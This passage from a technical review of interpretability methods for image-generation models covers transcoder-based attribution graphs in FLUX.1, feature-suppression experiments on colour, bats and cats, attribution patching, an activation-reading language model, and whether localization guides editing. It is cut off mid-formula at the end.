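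With strengths tuned on generated pictures, the selection method of SAeUron, an earlier concept-removal system, was best at removal, scoring 0.960 against 0.911 for ESSI. ESSI was best at insertion, scoring 2.64 against 2.48, but this difference is small and comes from a single random seed. The insertion score is also a weak measure of success. It compares how much a classifier's output changes for the inserted object and for other objects, but ignores whether the output rises or falls, so it doesn't show how many pictures came to contain the object.

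Baker ends by suggesting that neurons may be less polysemantic than people assume, in which case researchers may not need SAEs. In SDXL Turbo, however, features scored better on specificity than neurons in all four blocks, which counts against this. For steering toward one known result, an SAE offers little that a dense direction does not. The dense direction had the higher gain in all three of D-Scope's settings, and transferring whole updates was already highly effective in RIEBench. Sparse features are more useful when no picture of the desired result exists, or when someone wants to inspect what a direction responds to before using it.

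## The view that a concept is produced by paths between features

FLUX.1-schnell usually draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. A ranking of sparse features can show that a feature for red is active on the sign, but not why it is active despite the prompt. To explain this, Mazur and colleagues find the earlier features that raised or lowered its activation, and then the features that influenced those. In their view, such paths produce a concept, and scoring each component separately leaves the paths out.

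In the made-up cat network, for example, a diagram of the connections would show why ablating head A changes nothing and ablating head C removes the cat. DifFRACT, the method of Mazur and colleagues, produces such a diagram, called an attribution graph, for features inside FLUX.1. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the approach for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take pictures as input.

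### Tracing through an MLP

The main obstacle is the MLP sublayer. If one SAE describes the activations before an MLP and another describes those after it, an earlier feature can affect a later one through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. For example, a neuron might add the strengths of two features, subtract 2, and output zero if the result is negative. Raising the first feature from 0 to 1 then changes nothing if the second is off, but adds 1 to the output if the second has a strength of 2. The strength of the first feature's link can therefore vary between pictures, so measuring it on one picture is a poor guide to the rest.

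Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this problem by training transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE but has a different training target. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

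$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

As in an SAE, each feature $i$ has an activation $z_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. Its encoder direction $e_i$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, a feature in an early layer writes to the residual stream and a feature $j$ in a later layer reads from it. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

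$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on trained weights, so only $z_i$ varies with the input. The nonlinearity remains, but it is now inside each feature, and its output is a single number that the experimenter can record.

On language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity and accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

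For FLUX.1-schnell, Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one per stream in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks, each with 49,152 features. The MLPs' inputs change as the noise falls, so each transcoder first rescales and shifts its input according to the timestep. Without this adjustment, the text-stream transcoder in one block had about twice the error, and the one in another block needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features. The adjustment made little difference to the image-stream transcoders. At equal sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate as SAEs of the same design or slightly more accurate.

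They are still imperfect copies. When all 32 replaced their MLPs at every step, the model's pictures kept their composition but differed in textures and small objects, and the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. A graph of that altered model would describe how it produces a somewhat different picture, so the tracing procedure adds back what the copies miss.

### Building an attribution graph

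Each graph explains one target feature, at one position and one denoising step, for one prompt. The researchers run the unmodified model and record its activations. They then build what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model, which differs from the original in three ways:

1. Each attention layer keeps the attention weights from the recorded run. It still computes values from its input, so it becomes a fixed weighted sum.
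2. Each normalisation layer, which divides a token's vector by its spread, keeps the recorded divisor.
3. Each MLP sublayer becomes its transcoder plus the recorded error, which is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's prediction.

On the recorded input, the output stays the same. As long as the same features remain active, everything between them and the target is now addition and multiplication by constants. The target's preactivation $h^*$, meaning its total input before the ReLU, therefore splits exactly into a constant $b^*$, which collects biases and similar terms, and one contribution per source:

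$$h^* - b^* = \sum_s A_s$$

The sources are earlier features, transcoder errors, and the input embeddings, which are the encoded prompt and the noisy latent as they enter the first block. For a feature, the contribution is

$$A_s = z_s\,(g_s \odot \gamma_s)^\top d_s$$

This contribution is the feature's activation times the effect of one unit of activation on the target. As before, $d_s$ is the decoder direction, and $\gamma_s$ is the factor by which the block rescales each entry of its MLP output. The gradient $g_s$ measures how much $h^*$ changes when something is added to the residual stream at the source's position. One backward pass gives the contributions of all sources. The gradient also passes through joint attention, so a text feature active on the words "stop sign" can have an edge to an image feature. Because the attention weights come from one run, these edge weights hold only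 for that run, unlike the dot product between two transcoder features on a direct path.

As an invented example, let the target be a feature for red, at one patch of the stop sign that should be white.

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature active on "stop sign" | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Text feature active on "white" | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Transcoder errors | | | 2 |
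| Input embeddings | | | 1 |
| Sum | | | 10 |

If the constant $b^*$ is −3, the preactivation is 7 and the red feature is active. The word "white" lowers the preactivation, but not enough to turn the feature off. Setting the "stop sign" feature to zero would lower the preactivation to −5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The graphs of the real red feature have the same structure, with positive edges from features on the object's name and negative edges from features for the requested colour.

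The sum includes only direct contributions to the target. To find out what activated the "stop sign" feature, the researchers make it the next target and run another backward pass. They can't do this for every feature, so they start with the most influential ones and stop after 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. A feature's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the target. If a feature supplies half of the incoming contributions to a second feature, measured by absolute value, and the second supplies a fifth of those to the target, that path has a strength of 0.1.

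For an image feature, the graph typically has over 10,000 nodes, because the same feature has a separate node at each position. Merging the positions leaves about 900 nodes. Pruning then keeps all the error nodes and the nodes that carry 80% of the influence in each stream, which leaves about 310 nodes and 16,000 edges. People still have to group related features, propose a mechanism and test it by changing features during generation.

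Mazur and colleagues suppress a feature by multiplying it by a large negative factor, usually between −15 and −80, at every position and, in most experiments, at every step. In the invented example, a factor of −80 would turn the contribution of 12 into −960. An edge may show which way such a change pushes the target, but the exact sum no longer applies that far from the recorded run.

### A baseball bat and its context

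The five features whose suppression turned baseball bats into plain wooden sticks came from an attribution graph. Its target was a text feature in layer 11 that is active on the words "baseball bat". Mazur and colleagues took the most influential sources that are inactive on those words and called them context features. They compared these with a concept set of the target and four earlier features active on the same words. They applied both sets unchanged to all 16 prompts.

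Suppressing the concept set replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, often by turning the bat into a ball. In another 27.1%, it stripped the object's identity but kept its shape. Suppressing the context set replaced or removed the object in 6.3% of images, and stripped its identity but kept its shape in 87.5%. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable bat in 2.1% of images. On ambiguous prompts such as "a bat", where the model tends to draw the animal, amplifying the context features produced a baseball bat in 33% of images at a factor of 30 and in 70% at a factor of 100.

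A vision-language model given the annotators' instructions classified 53 of 114 stick-like objects as clear bats. Its labels gave the context set a success rate of 37.5% instead of 87.5%. This was still higher than the rate its labels gave the concept set, so the direction of the result holds.

The graph helped find these features, but it doesn't explain what they do, because it contains only the routes by which they activate the "baseball bat" feature. If they acted only through that feature, suppressing them should have had a weaker version of the effect of suppressing the concept set. Suppressing them produced a stick rather than a ball, so they probably also affect the picture by other routes.

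### A feature that holds cats down

The negative weights that Nguyen and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion might have inhibited a concept or supported a competing one. A graph allows a more specific hypothesis because each negative edge has a source and a target. In the graph of an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They proposed that this text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

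They tested this on 12 scenes, each with a dog version and a cat version of the prompt, and three starting noises. On the cat prompts, suppressing the cat features at −60 removed the cat in 88.9% of images. On the dog prompts, they tried three changes:

| Change | Images in which a cat appears |
|---|---|
| Suppressor feature at −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features at −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Dog features at −20 and suppressor at −30 | 13 of 36 |

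The second change removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but almost never replaced it with a cat. The combined change turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images, which suggests that a switch requires both weakening the dog and releasing the cat.

However, the comparison is confounded because the combined change also used a lower strength on the dog features. A factor of −60 might disrupt the picture so badly that no animal can form, while −20 alone might sometimes produce a cat. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differ in both respects. Applying −20 to the dog features alone would show whether the lower strength is enough to produce a cat, and replacing the suppressor with an unrelated text feature would show whether its negative edges matter.

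### Red stop signs

A graph takes 40 minutes to compute, so it should find better features than a faster method would. Mazur and colleagues tested this in their colour experiments, using three prompts on which the model tends to ignore the requested colour: a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. Suppressing the image feature for red corrected the colour in only a minority of pictures. When they also suppressed three text features from that feature's graph, which link objects with redness, they got the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures per prompt.

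Four features might work better than one simply because they change more of the model. The researchers therefore fixed the number at four and varied how they chose the three that accompany the red feature. They used eight prompts, including the original three, with 30 starting noises each. One annotator labelled the images blind. The table gives percentages of images.

| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
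|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph produces the requested colour more often than co-activation does (82.1% against 76.7%), but the difference is not statistically significant. Its advantage is that it destroys fewer objects (13.8% against 21.7%). That gap is also uncertain, because the difference was only 2.5 points, and not significant, when measured with the vision-language model.

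The failures also cluster by prompt. The graph's features destroyed the object in 33 images across the whole experiment, and 30 of those were all the images for one prompt, a blue strawberry on a white plate. Images from the same prompt are not independent cases, and with only eight prompts, replacing one or two could change the gap considerably. The rival rules also select features mechanically, while the researchers picked the graph's features themselves, so some of the advantage may come from their judgement.

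The result was stronger on two other models, although only the vision-language model judged those pictures. Among images that were red before the intervention, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9% on FLUX.1-dev and 65.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-activation. The graph's features destroyed 7.2% of objects on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 31.3% for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion they destroyed 33.3%, compared with 57.6%, which is still too many for a practical correction. The results on all three models favour choosing features from a graph, but co-activation is a strong alternative that doesn't need one.

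### How much a graph explains

The decomposition is exact, but much of it ends in nodes that have no interpretation. Across 51 pruned graphs of image features, earlier features supplied an average of 46% of the target's input above the constant. Error nodes, which include features the procedure never expanded, supplied 30%, and the input embeddings supplied 12%. The rest came from small contributions that the procedure dropped. Graphs of text features are far more complete, with earlier features supplying 84%. The baseball experiment targeted a text feature, but the cat and red features are image features, so their graphs are of the less complete kind.

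A graph also ends at its target. The graph of the red feature shows what activates that feature, but not how the feature turns a patch of the picture red. Only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks have transcoders, which leaves three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks without them. The researchers did not have enough computing power to add transcoders to the single-stream blocks. The interventions pass through the remaining blocks, so their results are real effects on pictures, but the path from the target to the picture is unknown. Each denoising step also needs its own graph, because the sources of a feature change as the image forms.

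Because a graph holds the attention weights fixed, it also omits any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. It therefore doesn't explain the weights that the head-based methods rely on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in language models through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. DifFRACT doesn't include this step.

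Even the edges that are present might misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a local replacement model can match every recorded activation and still work by a different mechanism. Mazur and colleagues tested this by ablating the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, one at a time, in the unmodified FLUX.1-schnell. They compared the resulting changes in the other 29 features with the influence the graph assigned to the ablated feature. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features. The first figure is close to the average of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model in a similar test.

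That is good evidence that strong paths tend to have large effects. But the test compares only the sizes of the changes, not their signs, so it can't confirm that a negative edge suppresses its target. It also measures effects on other features rather than on the generated images.

Another experiment tested edge size on images. A layer-12 image feature for reflections had one dominant source, a similar feature in layer 11. Suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 of 85 images, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of those 44. When the layer-12 feature was suppressed instead, the surface stayed intact in only 18 of 48 such images. Suppressing two control features in layer 11, whose edges were about 1% as strong, changed none of the 85 images. The vision-language model's ratings gave 16 successful removals for the layer-11 feature rather than 44, but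 the surface still stayed intact more often than with the layer-12 feature.

A graph can also depend on the type of transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders whose features write directly to several later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. DifFRACT's transcoders each write to one layer, which should make this shortcut harder. But the cross-layer paper also gives preliminary evidence that the two types sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

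Some graphs led to no useful intervention. For "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features that represent emptiness and are active on the word "without". When they amplified these features, 12.5% of images had no cat, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. They conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but does not pass it to the image stream. Alternatively, these features may respond to words about emptiness without representing the absence of a cat.

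The successful cases came from an exploratory search. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They say that whether an intervention later worked didn't affect which graphs they kept. This limits selection bias but doesn't make the cases representative. They tried only one or two intervention strengths in most experiments. It is unknown how often the graph of a randomly chosen feature would lead to a working intervention.

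## Do high-scoring components cause the concept?

Researchers can rank a network's components by attention score, gradient score or feature activation. Computing these scores doesn't change the network, so a ranking is only a prediction that changing the top components will affect the concept more than changing others would. This prediction failed for attention scores in Jeong and Lee's experiments on Stable Diffusion.

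In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested attention scores for tokens rather than heads. At each denoising step, they found the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3, and cut the attention to it almost to zero. That token had received about 9.5% of the total attention on average. Across 553 prompts, the CLIP score between picture and prompt fell by only 0.0005, and they had chosen to treat differences within 0.002 as negligible. But suppressing the most attended tokens changed the look of the pictures about six times as much as suppressing the same number of random tokens.

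Wu and Summa did not determine whether these tokens are meaningful words or padding, so their result doesn't contradict rankings based on attention to the concept's own word. But it does mean a large change in the picture is poor evidence of a change in the concept, so a test has to measure the two separately.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching tests a ranking directly. Let $a$ be a component's output in one generation, $a'$ its output in another, and $M$ a number that measures the concept. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ has the effect

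$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

Each component needs its own forward pass, which makes 1,368 passes for the heads of FLUX.1 at one denoising step and for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient of $M$ in the first generation:

$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)^\top\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that scoring takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. A component gets a large score if its output differs between the two generations and $M$ is sensitive to that difference. CAD's score is the same kind of estimate, but for setting weights to zero.

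The estimate can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates for a language model correlated only weakly with the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the curvature of $M$ and corrects for it with one extra calculation.

A correction for curvature at the starting point can't help if $M$ is completely flat there. Suppose $a$ is the strength of a "red" signal and $M(a) = \min(1, a)$ is how red a door looks, so increasing the signal beyond 1 has no effect. The signal is 3 in a picture of a red door and 0 in a picture of a blue one. Patching the blue door's value into the red door's generation lowers $M$ from 1 to 0. But the slope and curvature are both zero at $a = 3$, so the estimate predicts no change.

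The integrated-gradients variant replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ points on the way from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{IG}} = (a'-a)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a+\frac{i-0.5}{m}(a'-a)}$$

With $m = 3$, the points are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the gradients there are 0, 0 and 1.

| Estimate | Predicted change in $M$ |
|---|---|
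| Gradient at the red door's value ($a = 3$) | 0 |
| Gradient at the blue door's value ($a = 0$) | −3 |
| Average of three gradients along the path | −1 |
| True effect of patching | −1 |

The average is exact here because the bend in the function falls on the border between two steps. In general, it approaches the true value as $m$ grows. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends taking the gradient in the middle of each step, as above, because the error then shrinks as $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$.

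Many researchers interpolate the network's input rather than one component's output, so all components change together. This changes what the score means if components can replace each other. Suppose the earlier example had two interchangeable heads instead of weights, with $M = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both signals equal to 1. If both signals shrink together, each gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so each head gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, which correctly predicts the effect of removing both heads, but removing either head alone changes nothing. The averaged score is therefore better suited to choosing a group of components than to predicting the effect of each one alone.

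### A language model that reads the activations

The remaining difficulty is measuring the concept, because gradients from the finished image back to an early step can become unstable. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, measure it during generation. They trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer questions about the image being generated from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and call the trained model a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle.

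A small convolutional network condenses the 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors, which the language model receives along with the question. Yamamoto and colleagues trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generations. The questions cover both details in the prompt and details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is "capital letter a".

At step 6 of 28, the oracle correctly answered 66.6% of the questions about details that the prompt did not specify. A vision-language model given the image decoded at that step answered 43.5% correctly. With activations from the wrong pictures, the oracle's accuracy was 37.5%, so most of its accuracy above that level must come from the activations of the particular picture.

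The oracle could answer accurately from information that the generator doesn't use, so Yamamoto and colleagues ran a steering test. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable extra weights, to the generator's attention layers and trained it until the oracle chose the desired answer, for example "Pencil" rather than "Photography". If the oracle relied on patterns that the generator doesn't use, the adapter could change the oracle's answer to "Pencil" without making the generator produce a pencil sketch.

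They compared this with Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter from a pair of contrasting phrases. For each method, they used the strength that produced the attribute most often while keeping the average change to the picture below a limit. At the strictest limit, the oracle's adapter produced the attribute in 40.6% of pictures and Concept Sliders in 16.8%. At the loosest, the oracle's adapter reached 81.2% and Concept Sliders 75.8%. Training through the vision-language model gave 16.4% at the strictest limit and 31.2% at the loosest.

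The size of its lead over Concept Sliders is less certain. The researchers tried six strengths for the oracle's adapter but only four for Concept Sliders, each double the one before. With strengths spaced so widely, Concept Sliders may have had none just under the strict limit. The researchers also chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the results. The test supports the oracle as a measure of the concept, but because the adapter covered the attention layers of 21 blocks, the test provides little evidence about which components produce the concept.

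### Swapping the top components

To score components for door colour, Yamamoto and colleagues generate one picture from a prompt with a red door and another from the same prompt with a blue door, using the same starting noise. $M$ is the log-likelihood that the oracle assigns to its answer for the red door minus the log-likelihood of its answer for the blue one. If $w_c(u)$ is what component $c$ writes into the image stream for input $u$, and $\bar g_c$ is the average gradient at 32 points between the two inputs, the score is

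$$\big\langle w_c(u_a) - w_c(u_b),\ \bar g_c \big\rangle$$

Testing a new attribute requires only new prompts and a new question. The five attributes were render style, saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour. The researchers scored 1,375 components (attention heads, attention biases and MLPs) in the first 21 of the model's 24 blocks. They gave each joint-attention head separate scores for what it takes from text tokens and from image tokens.

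They then replaced the outputs of the top components with those from the other generation at all 28 steps, using new prompt pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, judged which value of the attribute each picture showed, and broken pictures counted as failures. Each percentage below comes from 80 pictures, 16 per attribute.

| Source of the ranking | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
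| Random choice | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| Vision-language model on the decoded image | 32.5 | 38.8 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| Oracle | 56.2 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

This is the broadest direct test of a component ranking in an image generator so far. Swapping 2.3% of the scored components usually changed the attribute, so the scores predict causal effects.

The comparison with random components makes the ranking look better than a fair draw would, because Yamamoto and colleagues excluded the oracle's 64 highest-scoring components from the draw. They also matched the random components to the top ones by kind, replacing an MLP with another MLP, for example. Only 21 of the 1,375 components are MLPs, and several early ones rank near the top, so the random sets could include only the weaker MLPs.

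They also didn't match the sets by activity. A component whose output differs greatly between the two generations is likely to change the picture more when swapped, even if it is unrelated to the attribute. The ranking from the vision-language model controls for this better, because it multiplies the same output differences by different gradients. The oracle's lead over that ranking is therefore more informative, but it comes mainly from two attributes. With 32 components, the oracle's success rate was 87.5% for render style and 68.8% for wetness, compared with 12.5% and 43.8% for the vision-language model's ranking. Both reached 87.5% for door colour, possibly because a half-formed image already shows a door's colour but not whether it will become an oil painting.

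The success rate also doesn't measure how much else in the picture changed. Swapping nearly all the components would copy the other picture and count as a success, so some of the increase in the rate with more components is expected.

### General and specific components

MLPs in the early blocks, especially the one in block 0, scored high for every attribute, while the other top components varied by attribute. An MLP that matters for door colour, wetness and style alike probably does something the generator needs for any picture.

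The swap may also exaggerate the role of block 0. Its MLP receives the partly denoised latent almost directly, so once the two generations have diverged, the MLP's output in the blue-door generation carries information about a picture that already has a blue door. Copying that output at every step may transfer the blue color even if other components determined it.

To separate general from specific importance, Yamamoto and colleagues also trained the steering adapter as before but attached it to only eight components. These were the top eight for the target attribute, the top eight for main subject, or eight random components of matching kinds. The table gives the percentage of 200 pictures that showed the target.

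| Target | Random | Top 8 for main subject | Top 8 for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door | 9.5 | 24.5 | 33.0 |
| Wet subject | 4.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Greyscale | 0.0 | 9.0 | 33.0 |
| Oil painting | 19.0 | 27.5 | 59.5 |
| Average | 8.1 | 16.9 | 34.4 |

The target's own components had the largest effect every time. Components for an unrelated attribute had half as much effect on average, and nearly three quarters as much for the blue door. The scores therefore partly reflect the specific attribute, but they also reflect a good deal of how influential components are in general.

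All of this evidence comes from one generator and one training run of the oracle per denoising step. Each run takes more than eight days on a single GPU, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not repeat the runs with other random seeds. They checked the oracle's answers with a second AI judge, which agreed with the first in over 90% of cases, but they did not compare the judgments of swapped or steered pictures with human ratings.

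### Whether a location tells where to edit

Even a correct ranking might not show a developer which part of the network to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found this in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each of 652 facts, they used causal tracing to measure how well each layer could restore the right answer. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers that tracing had identified.

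The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, success was slightly lower for facts with stronger tracing effects there.

The average editing score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these cases the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, and that an edit at an unused layer can override what the others supply.

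Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that even a comparison with random components can mislead. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, another language model, and chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding the average difference between the activations for true and false answers made the model more truthful, while the same procedure at random heads often did nothing. They then optimized the edit for each set of heads instead of using the average difference. With optimized edits, random heads worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five were equally effective, and none of those five had distinguished true from false answers well.

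The chosen heads initially had an advantage because the edit was weak. The choice of heads and the direction of the edit both came from the same activation statistics, so poorly ranked heads also got poor directions.

This problem also affects the closest comparison in image generators. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as which president Stable Diffusion XL draws for "a photo of the USA president". For each self-attention layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the choice from the activations, and used the classifier's weights as a steering direction. Steering toward Barack Obama at the 20 layers with the best classifiers succeeded in 83% of 100 pictures, compared with 51% at 20 random layers and 91% at all 70 layers.

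Steering the chosen layers worked better than steering random ones and damaged the pictures less than steering every layer. But layers with worse classifiers also had worse directions, as in the truthfulness experiment. The model sometimes draws Obama without steering, so part of the 51% may not be due to steering.

Zaleska and colleagues report another result that is closer to what Hase and colleagues found. They tried to even out gender, age and race in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of people by steering or fine-tuning either the self-attention or the cross-attention layers. The table shows how far the pictures remained from the desired mix, so lower is better.

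| Change to the model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering at cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering at self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning at cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning at self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering clearly worked better in self-attention, but fine-tuning for age and race worked worse there. The best location therefore depends on the kind of edit as well as the concept. It may also depend on the prompt, since studies of concepts named in the prompt have usually pointed to cross-attention.

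Other results are more favourable to localization. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine the words written on signs and other objects. They copied the text keys and values from a prompt with a different word into one attention layer at a time. This strongly affected the written text in only one of 24 layers in Stable Diffusion 3 and three of 70 in Stable Diffusion XL. Fine-tuning only those layers improved the written text while preserving the quality and variety of the images.

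Patching the single layer in Stable Diffusion 3 removed most of the old word but did not reliably write the new one. The match with the old word fell from 0.544 to 0.266, close to the 0.231 that the unpatched pictures scored against the new word by chance overlap. The match with the new word rose only from 0.231 to 0.333.

Zarei and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the located blocks of diffusion transformers works better for the task and disturbs other behaviour less. Basu and colleagues (2024) edited objects and facts more successfully by updating the located layers than by updating all layers. These results are useful for editing generators, but a smaller edit may do less damage wherever it is made. Testing whether the location matters requires a comparison with an equally small edit elsewhere that has its own optimised direction. The eight-component steering experiment on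 Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes closest to this test because it trained an adapter for each set of components, and the located components kept their advantage. However, it used only one training recipe and one strength, so better-trained edits to the random components might still work as well.

### Zeroing and swapping

The intervention used can also affect whether a component appears to cause a concept. Zeroing a component removes everything it outputs, including parts unrelated to the concept. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes an extreme case in Stable Diffusion 3, where a few activations reach values of around 150. These activations stay nearly constant across 1,000 prompts, though their size changes with the timestep.

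Suppose a component writes such an activation along with a small colour signal, so that its output is (150, 2) for a red door and (150, −1) for a blue one. Zeroing the red door's output shifts it by 150 in one direction and by 2 in the other, and a ruined picture would be no evidence about colour. Replacing it with the blue door's output changes only the colour signal, by 3, because whatever the two generations share cancels out.

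Despite that advantage, a swap can't detect a component that both generations need equally, such as head C in the made-up cat network. Zeroing is therefore the better test of which components the model needs to generate a door at all, although swapping is better for finding those that distinguish a red door from a blue one.

Swaps can damage pictures too. According to *ActErase* (2026), replacing entire feature maps often disrupts unrelated content, so its method replaces only the parts associated with the concept. The two generations should also start from the same noise. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined one block of a text-to-image model and found a handful of image patches with values about a hundred times the median. These patches lay away from the object, and their positions depended on the starting noise and the image's content. A swap between generations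 with different noise could put these large values in the wrong places and damage the picture for that reason alone.

### A common test for weights, heads and features

Existing experiments can't show which kind of component is best, because each research group ranked its own kind and tested it with its own intervention. A decisive experiment would rank heads, weights and features for the same concepts in the same model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a natural choice, since researchers have already scored weights, features and whole components in versions of it.

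Swapping could serve as the common intervention for heads, features and weights. For a head or a feature, the experimenter replaces its output with the one from the other generation. Weights are the same in both generations, so the experimenter swaps their contributions instead. If $W_S$ contains only the selected weights of a layer, with zeros elsewhere, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the layer's inputs in the two generations, then $W_S x_a$ can be replaced with $W_S x_b$. The sets of components being compared should change the image stream by the same total amount, since matching them by number would treat 32 heads as comparable to 32 weights.

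Each ranked set would need three controls made of the same kind of component: a random set, an activity-matched set that scores low but whose outputs differ just as much between the two generations, and the top set for another concept. People would judge whether the concept changed and how much of the rest of the picture stayed the same, over many prompts and starting noises. If the high-scoring sets did no better than the activity-matched ones, the scores would only be measuring activity. If weights, heads and features all beat their controls by similar margins, they would probably be different descriptions of the same computation, and researchers could choose whichever was most convenient.

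## Do the responsible components change during denoising?

The weights of a diffusion model stay fixed during denoising, but its input changes from pure noise to an almost finished picture. A component that matters for generating a cat at the first step may therefore do little at the last. Deleting a weight removes it from every step, so a ranking used for deletion should measure each weight's total effect across steps. A method that suppresses heads or features during generation can target different ones at different steps, but this requires a ranking for each step.

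### Scoring a component over many steps

Researchers often average scores over steps. Nguyen and colleagues average their weight scores over random timesteps, and Zhang and colleagues update their head vectors with a running average as denoising proceeds. The invented scores below, for a four-step model, show how averaging can hide differences between steps.

| Component | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
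|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Image feature | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Early MLP | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention head | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Three of these components act at different times but have the same average. The attention head promotes the concept at the first step and opposes it at the last, so its average is zero, which makes it look irrelevant.

An average also needs a common scale. In one block of Stable Diffusion XL, the features that respond to a concept become steadily weaker as the noise falls, so a plain average would mostly reflect the early steps. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, correct for this by working with shares. Let $p_j^+(t)$ be feature $j$'s share of the total feature activation in its block at step $t$ on prompts that contain the concept, and $p_j^-(t)$ its share on matched prompts without it. The score is

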